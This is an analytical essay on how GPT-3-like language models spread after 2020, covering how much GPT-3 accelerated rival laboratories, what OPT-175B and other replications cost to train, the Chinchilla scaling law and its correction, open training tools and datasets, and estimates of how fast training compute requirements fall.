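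| Basis of the estimate | Months after May 2020 | Weight | Months × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth in training compute | 25 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Upper edge of that growth | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One researcher's opinion | 12 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 10.9 |

To estimate when average growth would have reached GPT-3's training compute of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, Cottier extended several trend lines through the training compute of earlier models. The line for language models, which rose about sixfold a year, reached that level in October 2021, 17 months after GPT-3. The other lines gave delays of 9 to 75 months, and the weighted average of all the lines was 25 months.

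That method estimates when an average notable model would have used as much compute as GPT-3. But GPT-3 was the most ambitious model of its day, and such models often use about ten times as much compute as the trend predicts. For the next estimate, Cottier therefore calculated when the trend line for language models would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. The result was July 2020, two months after the paper. The last estimate comes from the researcher at the AI safety lab, who thought GPT-3 had pushed other labs towards scaling about a year early.

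The weighted total is 11 months, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17. This estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Leaving out the 75-month outlier reduces it to about 9 months, and weighting the three methods equally raises it to 13. The larger problem is that the methods disagree widely, and the one Cottier considered closest to the right question gives only two months. The first two methods also rely on the same data. At sixfold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 15 months, which matches the gap between 17 and 2 months for the language line. Cottier acknowledges that the shared data should widen the interval.

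Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up scaling work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. This estimate is lower than the 11-month surprise partly because Turc had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. Interest in large pretrained models had also been growing since 2018, when OpenAI published the first GPT and Google published BERT, a model that learns by filling gaps in text. The interval is wide because Cottier knew almost nothing about either company's plans in 2020.

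Direct evidence that GPT-3 influenced other laboratories comes mainly from DeepMind. Its paper on Gopher describes the model as "inspired by" GPT-3, and Irving told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". But Irving also said that the scaling work was already under way, and by late 2020 DeepMind had a larger model than OpenAI's. Since DeepMind started in 2019 and finished in 2020, it would probably have built such a model without much help from GPT-3. Microsoft was also building large language models and had held the record for the largest shortly before GPT-3, and people at OpenAI worried that someone else would publish first.

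Cottier also cites the timing of the announcements as evidence that most rivals started after they had seen GPT-3's results. Nobody disclosed a similar model for a year after the paper, although such projects seem to have taken only about three months from start to trained model. Gopher weakens this argument, because its developer finished the model and told nobody for a year, and other laboratories may have done the same.

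GPT-3 probably led its strongest rivals to build similar models months earlier than they otherwise would have. This estimate does not cover the other developers. A working example may have mattered much more to AI21 Labs than to DeepMind, because AI21 had raised $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo and had to risk a good part of that on one model.

### Was the paper riskier than the model?

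OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights because it thought the trained model was the hardest thing for a malicious user to recreate. The paper seemed safer to publish because it described a larger version of a known design. Toby Shevlane, who interviewed OpenAI staff and others about how developers release AI, reported that some researchers concerned about risk thought the paper was more dangerous than the weights, because it showed that more data and computing brought impressive abilities. They thought this would speed up the whole field and leave less time to prepare for advanced AI.

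Howard had made a similar point about GPT-2. Withholding GPT-3's weights again held back people without money or skill, but a company with its own data centres could train such a model itself, and the paper gave it evidence that doing so was worthwhile. Such companies were also the most likely to build something more powerful.

OpenAI seems to have seen some of this risk. It published the paper without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results, and the paper dwelt on the model's weaknesses. For about six weeks afterwards, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. Searches rose sharply in mid-July, when early users of OpenAI's paid interface began posting examples on Twitter. The most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working software, and by about 20 July people were posting roughly 900 tweets about GPT-3 every three hours.

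Cottier ranks this publicity as the most important factor in speeding the diffusion of GPT-3-like models, ahead of free computing and shared software, but admits that its influence on any particular developer is very uncertain. Search figures measure public curiosity, and researchers at DeepMind did not need Twitter to find OpenAI's paper, though the excitement may have helped them argue for a budget. The publicity may have mattered more to executives, investors and governments, who were less likely to read a long technical paper. China had the highest share of searches, followed by South Korea, and the United States came 17th. Both China and South Korea produced GPT-3-like models within about a year and a half. The country ranking deserves some caution, since mainland China blocks Google and the people who search with it there are not typical.

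### The wider field turns later

Research papers show when the change reached people outside the large laboratories. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) gives yearly counts of LLM papers in computer science, using a language model to identify them from their titles and abstracts.

| Year | Papers on large language models | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 503 | |
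| 2020 | 1,105 | +120% |
| 2021 | 1,595 | +44% |
| 2022 | 2,027 | +27% |
| 2023 | 3,854 | +90% |
| 2024 | 7,109 | +84% |

Growth slowed in 2021 and 2022, which suggests that GPT-3 did not redirect the whole field at once. Earlier models such as BERT contributed a lot to the doubling in 2020, since GPT-3 appeared only in May and papers take months to write and review. The second surge began in 2023, when OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT and researchers could download some large models. The companies in the table of 13 models had made their decisions two or three years earlier.

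*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports the same turning point in a separate count of papers at five leading AI conferences. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords. That number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, nearly a fifth of all papers. During 2024, large language models overtook reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, as the most common topic.

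The change was greatest among researchers who specialise in language. *LLLMs* (2025) found that, by late 2024, language models were the subject of 75% of papers at the field's main conferences, those of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The share was just over 30% in its sample of papers from arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review.

Many of the authors behind this growth were already language researchers, who changed their methods and often where they published. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracked active researchers in the field and found that the ACL conferences' share of their papers held at around 80% from 2015 to 2020, then fell to 63% by 2025. The share going to general machine-learning conferences rose from 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. The analysis places the turn between 2020 and 2022, which is consistent with GPT-3's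 influence. However, the shift is statistically significant whichever year from 2017 to 2022 is used to divide the data, so it cannot be attributed to a single paper.

By 2026, paper counts had become a poorer measure of how many people were working on a subject, because language models were helping to write papers. ArXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, a monthly record. From October it limited each person to two new submissions a month, citing a rise in thin, fragmented and machine-written work.

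## Computing, skill and shared tools: what a comparable model took to train

Researchers who had read the GPT-3 paper knew what to build and roughly how, but they still needed millions of dollars' worth of computing and engineers who could keep hundreds of GPUs working on one model for weeks. Both became easier to get between 2020 and 2022. Meta's OPT-175B is the best evidence of how much easier, because Meta set out to match GPT-3, while most other developers were trying to build something different.

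### From $49 million to $6 million

Cottier estimated what each project took. The brackets give 90% intervals, and the dollar figures cover computing only.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| Whole project | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

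The final run produces the finished model. Developers also pay for preliminary experiments and failed attempts, which Cottier assumed bring the total to about three times the cost of the final run, with a range of two to five. That multiplier is based on Cottier's judgement and one expert's opinion, so the first row is more reliable than the second.

Better chips explain most of the fall. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on NVIDIA V100 GPUs in a Microsoft data centre that had 10,000 of them. Meta used 992 of the newer A100s. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second at its peak, compared with 125 trillion for a V100, and in 2022 Google rented out the two chips at similar prices. Meta also kept its chips busier. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports up to 147 trillion operations a second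 per GPU, or 47% of the peak. The reported figure for GPT-3 is 21%, or about 26 trillion. On these numbers, each of Meta's GPUs did five to six times as much work per hour as each of OpenAI's. Cottier cautions that developers may measure utilisation, the percentage of peak speed achieved, in different ways.

The 47% also leaves out the time when the machines were not training. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on a later model, puts OPT-175B at 809,472 GPU-hours, or 34 days on 992 GPUs. At Meta's top speed, the run should have taken 25 days. Some of the extra time probably went on problems that Zhang and colleagues describe. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the team replaced more than 100 machines. Sometimes the loss shot up, and the engineers had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and continue with a lower learning rate. Averaged over all 34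 days, utilisation was about 35%.

Cottier's $1.7 million covers an uninterrupted run at Google's list price of $2.93 per A100-hour. The full 809,472 hours would cost $2.4 million at that price, although a customer of Meta's size would expect a discount. GPT-3 would have needed about 3.3 million V100-hours at 21% utilisation, four times OPT-175B's total. *BLOOM* (2022) also reports a fourfold difference in energy use, with 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3 and 324 for OPT-175B. Meta's paper reports that OPT-175B had a seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint, but that figure also reflects cleaner electricity. Fourfold is probably a better estimate of the technical saving than the sevenfold drop in Cottier's dollar figures.

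Cottier first thought OPT-175B was closer to GPT-3, but in January 2023 added a note to the study saying that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. Meta therefore paid much less for a model that was probably weaker, and nobody has worked out what it would have cost to match GPT-3 fully in 2022.

### How money can replace skill

Cottier uses a simple model to show how a developer's skill affects the bill:

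cost = K × Q × P × R / U

Q is the compute for the final run, and P is the list price of an operation on a chip running at full speed. The other three terms depend on the developer. K is the project's total compute divided by the final run's, R is the fraction of the list price that the developer pays, and U is utilisation.

For GPT-3, Q is 3.14 × 10²³ operations. At $2.93 an hour, an A100 running at its peak speed costs $0.0026 per million billion operations, so Q × P comes to about $820,000. This assumes that the first training run succeeds and that the chips always run at peak speed. The table multiplies this figure by values that Cottier considers plausible for different teams. The 0.63 reflects Google's discount for a one-year commitment, and Cottier assumes that owning the hardware cuts the cost to 0.3 of the list price.

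| Budget | Team | K | R | U | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Leading laboratory with its own hardware | 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | $0.98 million |
| $3 million | Start-up with four experienced engineers | 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | $2.9 million |
| $10 million | Four people with two years' experience between them | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | $8.6 million |

The least experienced team pays almost nine times as much as the leading laboratory because it wastes more on trial runs (a factor of 2.5), leaves its chips idle more often (1.7) and rents its computing (2.1). Cottier groups all three under "talent", reasoning that the best teams tend to work where the data centres are, but a company can own a data centre without having good engineers. Skill alone therefore explains only the first two factors, or about a fourfold gap.

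Cottier estimates that only the leading laboratories could have matched GPT-3 by May 2022 on a total computing budget of $2 million (90% interval $0.5–5 million), while the team of four could have done so with $10 million ($3–30 million). Cottier is 70% confident that this is roughly right. Such a team could hardly raise $10 million by itself, so mostly only teams with a sponsor can make up for less skill by spending more.

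EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX-20B, is one check on these assumptions. The volunteers reached 117 trillion operations a second per A100 (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022, *GPT-NeoX-20B*), which is a utilisation of 0.375. They spent about a third of their compute on preliminary work, so K was 1.5, better than Cottier assumes even for a leading laboratory. With those values and a one-year rental discount, a run the size of GPT-3's would cost $2.1 million. But the volunteers had already trained several smaller models, and Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that they "probably got a bit lucky". A larger model would also have been harder to run efficiently.

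The main difficulty is memory. GPT-3's weights take up 350 gigabytes, training requires extra records on top of that, and the largest A100 holds only 80 gigabytes, so engineers have to split the model. They can divide the arithmetic within each layer among several GPUs (tensor parallelism) or put different layers on different GPUs (pipeline parallelism). They can also run several copies of the model on different text and combine the results (data parallelism). EleutherAI had 12 servers with eight GPUs each. It split each layer between two GPUs and the stack of layers into four stages, so that one copy filled one server and the 12 copies trained side by side. This kept the heaviest traffic inside each server, where the connections are fastest.

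People who can do this are scarce. Cottier found that about 40% of the members of teams that built GPT-3-like models worked on this kind of infrastructure. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory told Cottier that universities struggle to hire such engineers, because PhD students have little incentive to build a codebase. Cottier estimates that computing made up 87% of the combined cost of computing and pay (90% interval 64–98%), but the small share spent on pay understates how hard it is for universities to find these engineers.

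### The Chinchilla law and a smaller GPT-3

In March 2022, two months after Meta finished training OPT-175B, Jordan Hoffmann's team at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. The team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The results implied that model size and text should grow at the same rate, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had advised spending most of any extra compute on size. The implied ratio was roughly 20 tokens for each parameter, compared with 1.7 for GPT-3. DeepMind then trained the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla with the same compute as the much larger Gopher, which it clearly outperformed.

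Later researchers traced the disagreement to details of the experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes two such studies. One attributed it to how Kaplan's group counted the last layer's computation, how long the group took to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and its failure to retune the training algorithm for each model size. The other found that much of the gap came from not counting the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

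Hoffmann's team fitted this formula to its results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The other two terms are the loss added by the model's finite size and by the finite amount of text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the loss is 1.69 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 2.00. (Kaplan's formula gives a different loss for GPT-3 because his group used different text.) Four-fifths of the avoidable loss therefore came from a shortage of text, and a developer could reach the same loss with a much smaller model by training it on more text.

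Cottier calculated that a model with about 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, reaches the same loss with the least compute. Its loss is 1.69 + 0.14 + 0.17, again 2.00. By the 6ND rule, training it takes 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 took.

This answer looks suspicious, because it calls for 78 tokens per parameter when DeepMind itself had used about 20 for Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They recovered the results of 240 training runs by reading the position and colour of each point in one of DeepMind's charts, then fitted the formula again. DeepMind's published numbers did not fit the points. Part of the trouble was rounding: the last exponent was really 0.2849, and shortening it to 0.28 inflates the text penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, because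 DeepMind's researchers had averaged the errors when they should have added them up. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this. The corrected formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Repeating Cottier's sum with each version gives quite different models.

| Version of the formula | Loss of GPT-3 | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Share of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
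| DeepMind, rounded | 2.00 | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 78 | 0.33 |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 1.98 | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 52 | 0.41 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.01 | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 19 | 0.61 |

Under the corrected fit of the Chinchilla scaling law, matching GPT-3 takes about 40% less compute than GPT-3 used, whereas Cottier had expected two-thirds less. The minimum is 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which is well above Cottier's threshold for a GPT-3-like model, so the definition is sounder than it first seemed.

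The corrected numbers are uncertain too, since they come from a little over half of DeepMind's runs. The general advice looks more reliable than any one set of values. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* altered the original analysis in various ways and found that its recommendations held. Fitting the formula still involves some arbitrary choices. The standard procedure searches from 4,500 starting points and keeps the best result, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the choice of those points as "entirely heuristic".

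Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on any particular task either. Cottier points to AlexaTM 20B, a model close to the 15-billion-parameter recipe, which beat GPT-3 on some tests. The smaller size may have mattered to a follower as much as the saving in compute. The weights of a 41-billion-parameter model take up 82 gigabytes, so engineers have far less work to do splitting the model across chips. But the follower has to find two and a half times as much text as OpenAI used.

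### The diffusion cascade

OpenAI had kept GPT-3's training software private, and other organisations filled the gap, each for its own reasons.

The most important tool was the code for NVIDIA's Megatron model, which the company released in September 2019. The release suited NVIDIA because it sells the chips such code runs on. In April 2021 a paper on an expanded version, Megatron-LM, explained how to combine the three kinds of parallelism across thousands of GPUs. Microsoft's DeepSpeed, also free, saves memory by dividing the training algorithm's records among the GPUs. The developers of GPT-NeoX-20B, Jurassic-1-Jumbo and BLOOM used both tools, and Meta used Megatron-LM for OPT-175B. Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, told Cottier that the tools were frustrating and slow to extend but that Megatron-LM was "really fast". Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who had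 copied GPT-2, told Shevlane that a high-school student could do the same with Megatron's code and enough money.

Training data spread in a similar way. EleutherAI's volunteers put together the Pile, 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, books, court opinions and computer code. AI21 Labs confirmed to EleutherAI that it had trained Jurassic-1 on the Pile, and Meta used parts of it for OPT-175B, so two much richer companies benefited from the volunteers' work. Meta still had to clean the data. Its researchers, Zhang and colleagues, found it full of duplicates and left out sections that made training unstable.

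Followers also copied OpenAI's published settings (hyperparameters). Black and colleagues did not have the resources to test settings at full size, so they used GPT-3's batch size (the amount of text processed at each step) and picked a learning rate between those of its 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions. They admit that the result was almost certainly not optimal. Cottier estimates that knowing the settings saves 8% of the total compute cost of replicating GPT-3 (90% interval 1–20%), or about $440,000.

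Cottier also tried to measure these resources in time. Several of the estimates are for things OpenAI did not publish, so they measure how much time a follower lost by having to make its own versions.

| Resource | Project | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's settings, published | GPT-NeoX-20B | Saved two weeks (0–6 weeks) |
| GPT-3's training code, not published | GPT-NeoX-20B | Would have saved two months (1–6 months) |
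| GPT-3's training code, not published | OPT-175B | Would have saved two weeks (1–6 weeks) |
| A large enough dataset and the code to prepare it, not available | GPT-NeoX-20B | Cost four weeks (1–10 weeks) |
| The Pile, published | OPT-175B | May have saved more than a week |

These are educated guesses. Cottier based the two-month estimate on the project's public code, which EleutherAI's part-time contributors worked on for more than a year. There is no separate figure for Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed, but Cottier ranks open tools as the strongest driver of the cascade, ahead of published methods, smaller models and datasets. Across the rows, lacking the same code delays a volunteer group about four times as long as Meta, which is plausible.

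Google, DeepMind and OpenAI gained very little from published training code because they had their own private code. Cottier is 90% confident that training code published a year or more after a new model speeds up the top developers' later releases by no more than a month. A cascade of this kind mainly helps trailing organisations reach a level that the leaders have already passed.

Smaller groups also needed free computing. Cottier does not estimate its effect in weeks, presumably because they could not have trained such models without it. Google's research programme lent TPU chips to EleutherAI, as it had to the students who copied GPT-2. CoreWeave, which was then setting up a cloud-computing business, provided the GPUs for GPT-NeoX-20B. In return, EleutherAI tested the hardware and helped CoreWeave learn what customers training large models would need. Two French state research agencies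 gave the BLOOM project about €3 million worth of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer.

### Was computing the main barrier?

Rethink Priorities names access to computing as the main factor that held back the development of GPT-3-like models, and Cottier puts engineering expertise second. The claim about computing is wrong for Google, which had the chips but not the conviction to build such a model. Groups that wanted a GPT-3-like model but had no data centre are a better test. EleutherAI is the clearest case because it was founded to replicate GPT-3.

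EleutherAI began with free TPUs from Google, but these were not enough. It started the GPT-NeoX code in December 2020 and finished training the 20-billion-parameter model on CoreWeave's machines in January 2022. Its members paid for none of the computing. Cottier estimates that training took 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's total. The true share was probably lower. Black and colleagues report 150,000 training steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or 472 billion tokens. Under the 6ND rule, that comes to 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 18% of GPT-3's total.

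EleutherAI's 96 GPUs could do that much work in 58 days at the speed they reached. A run the size of GPT-3's would have taken them almost 11 months without interruptions. Sid Black told Cottier that the group would probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs, but CoreWeave was limited by its budget and a shortage of chips.

One participant in EleutherAI disputes this account and says that the group stopped at 20 billion parameters partly by choice. Black and colleagues wanted researchers outside the big companies to be able to study the model, and a model of that size can run on two high-end gaming cards, whereas GPT-3's weights would need several of the most expensive data-centre chips. But the group had 96 GPUs, about a tenth of what Meta had, and Biderman described it to Cottier as "quite compute-constrained". The participant's objection makes GPT-NeoX-20B weaker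 evidence that EleutherAI tried to build a GPT-3 and failed for lack of chips, but it does not suggest that the group had enough chips to train one.

It is harder to say whether EleutherAI also had the skill to train a comparable model. Black later put the chance that it did at 40–50%. Cottier seems undecided, giving "more than 20%" in one part of the study and 65% in another. Nobody at EleutherAI had yet dealt with the failures that Meta ran into when using ten times as many GPUs.

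BLOOM comes closest to showing what would have happened with more computing. Like GPT-NeoX-20B, it relied heavily on volunteers and used Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, and Biderman was a leading contributor to both models. *LLaMA* puts BLOOM's training at 1.08 million A100-hours, roughly eight times what GPT-NeoX-20B needed at its reported speed. BLOOM's developers finished the 176-billion-parameter model in July 2022, six months after EleutherAI finished GPT-NeoX-20B. Besides having the French grant, BLOOM differed in that Stas Bekman, the engineer who seems to have contributed most to it, worked for Hugging Face.

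## Falling training costs and the growing number of models

A developer starting after BLOOM could have trained a model as good as BLOOM for less money, because chips and training methods kept improving. Falling costs let more organisations build a GPT-3-like model. They also help the richest developers, which can spend the savings on training better models.

### Two effects of cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance:

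p = f_a(f_h(i))

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper over time because each dollar buys more computing operations and the same number of operations achieves better performance. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that correctly classified 93% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, and by 2021 it cost $5.

As the price of a given level of performance falls, more organisations can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect.

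Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on each training run, a company $5 million and a research group $100,000. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year. If better software also cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, a reduction towards the low end of current estimates, the price of any fixed capability falls by a factor of 4.5 a year. Say capability X costs $100 million to train in year 0. The last three columns show what each budget buys, valued at year-0 prices.

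| Year | Price of X | Laboratory | Company | Research group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $5 million | $0.1 million |
| 1 | $22 million | $450 million | $23 million | $0.5 million |
| 2 | $4.9 million | $2.0 billion | $101 million | $2.0 million |
| 3 | $1.1 million | $9.1 billion | $456 million | $9.1 million |
| 4 | $240,000 | $41 billion | $2.1 billion | $41 million |
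| 5 | $54,000 | $185 billion | $9.2 billion | $185 million |

The company can train X in year 2, and the research group can after about four and a half years. But by year 2 the laboratory can use its $100 million for training that would once have cost $2 billion. If a new capability, Y, appears at that level, the laboratory gets Y when the company gets X, and the company doesn't get Y until year 4.

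This example keeps every budget fixed, but *From AGI to ASI* estimates that hardware investment has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. If the laboratory's spending grew that fast and the company's stayed at $5 million, the company would still get X in year 2, but it would not reach the laboratory's year-5 level until year 10, so its delay would grow from two years to five. Real followers can shorten this delay by raising their own budgets or building on models that others publish.

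Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread in the same order, so the largest spenders would usually encounter them first and have some time to prepare before others caught up. Specialised biological models may be an exception. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, over a thousand times less than GPT-3, and a fairly small group could afford to train a specialised model with that much compute.

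### When the leader's advantage shrinks

Performance on some tasks has an upper limit, which lets other developers catch up with the leaders. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer gains almost nothing by spending more on that problem.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models will converge in a similar way. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit equally from better chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). The loss follows a version of the Chinchilla law:

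L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

C is effective compute, meaning the number of operations a developer uses multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Both developers start with a loss of 2.55. The gap between their losses widens to 0.20 after a little over three years and then narrows. By year ten the richer developer is spending about $340 million on a run, and its loss is only 0.09 lower than the other developer's.

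The timing depends heavily on the exponent. With the smaller exponent from Kaplan's scaling law, the gap keeps growing for about a decade. Their evidence from real models is also inconclusive. The best models within a fixed price range for users had been catching up with the leaders, but for models of a fixed size, the gap seemed constant or growing.

A small difference in loss can still matter a great deal. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, including Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2026) shows that whether models converge in ability depends on how one measures it. If a score has an upper limit, as a percentage does, the gap always closes eventually. If it has no limit, the gap closes only when the score grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly.

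Two models that get each step of a task right 99% and 99.9% of the time score less than one point apart on a test of single steps. But on a 100-step task where any mistake causes failure, the first succeeds 37% of the time and the second 90%. A programmer who checks the work after every step would hardly notice the difference, but one who wants to leave the model alone all day would pay a lot for the more reliable model. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so followers could remain well behind on long tasks after catching up on most exams. Pilz and colleagues similarly point out that being slightly better than an opponent can be worth a great deal in financial trading and lawsuits.

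### Developers with better methods

The three-actor example also assumes that everyone has the same algorithms. OpenAI described GPT-2's design in 2019, but in 2023 it published almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues expect such secrecy to widen the leaders' advantage, since methods then spread mainly when employees change jobs, information leaks, or another team makes the same discovery.

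Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this advantage. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and related each one's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, to its training compute, release date and developer. They found that Microsoft needed about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed for the same score, while DeepSeek, a Chinese company, needed a little under half. Efficiency also varied within companies, with a 41-fold difference between their more and less efficient models.

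Even so, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. That figure looks too high. They assume that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, some 5,000 times as much as the leading model in their first period. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make the increase about 80-fold. By Mertens and colleagues' own formula, an 80-fold increase would explain about three-fifths of the improvement, whereas they find that compute can account for all of it. However, compute was still the largest factor when they repeated the analysis without the least reliable compute estimates.

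Private methods seem to matter most for small models. Among the main developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for a Google model to 10^21.4 for NVIDIA's Minitron 4B. But the 6ND rule implies that NVIDIA trained Minitron on only about 100 billion tokens, which was possible because it made the model by cutting down a larger one. The 10^21.4 figure excludes the compute used to train that larger model, so an organisation training a model from scratch would not get the full 50-fold saving.

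### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Researchers usually express software progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A tenfold rate means the same performance takes a tenth as much compute as it did a year earlier. The figure normally includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms.

The most widely used estimate comes from a 2024 analysis of 231 language models by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and others, who found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell roughly threefold each year. The estimate assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which Mertens and colleagues' results contradict.

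Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They combined scores from 38 tests into one capability scale and related each model's capability to its training compute F:

capability = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the gain from more compute, and b rises as software improves. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in size but share a training method. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Dividing b's annual rise by k and taking the exponential shows that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about sixfold a year. The result depends heavily on the family used, as Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold fall.

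*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how much less compute later models needed to match earlier ones. The median reduction across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and the 60-fold figure in the title gives more weight to the levels Scher considered most informative. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), in which Ho reviews this work, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, which also covers training after pretraining.

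| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025, overall expectation | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Mertens and colleagues, 2026, progress shared by all developers | about 3.4-fold | |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Mertens and colleagues report a 7.5-fold gain between periods whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, which works out at 3.4-fold a year.

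In the three-actor example, the company could train X after 13 months and the research group after two and a half years at Ho's tenfold rate. At a twofold rate, the bottom of Ho's range, the company would wait nearly three years and the research group more than six.

The price of using models gives only a rough check on how fast training costs are falling, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of cheaper chips and competition between sellers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates the contribution of algorithms at 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8), based on open-weight models.

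*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It used thousands of models to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, then tested whether the limits from earlier models held for later ones. They held closely on four of six benchmarks, but the limit in mathematics kept rising. If software were cutting the compute needed for every task tenfold a year, later models should have exceeded the old limits quite often. Progress may therefore be much slower on some tasks than the averages suggest.

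### Do small developers get the same gains?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, doubt that a single yearly rate can apply to everyone. The 2024 analysis implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, they removed modern improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements and the move to transformers gave less than a tenfold gain at that scale.

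They then trained models of several sizes and compared transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending those curves to the scale of leading models in 2023 gives this breakdown:

- Moving from LSTMs to transformers saved a factor of 352.
- Changing from Kaplan's balance of size and data to Chinchilla's saved a factor of 3.7.
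- All the other improvements saved a factor of 2.6.

Multiplying these gives a total gain of about 3,400-fold. The transformer and Chinchilla gains make up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and both depend on size. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold over the whole period, or about 1.3-fold a year. Combined with cheaper chips, that would roughly double what the research group's budget buys each year, instead of multiplying it by 4.5.

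Some measured progress also comes from richer developers using a known algorithm at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with ordinary transformers. A follower that already uses transformers can't get the gain over LSTMs again by waiting.

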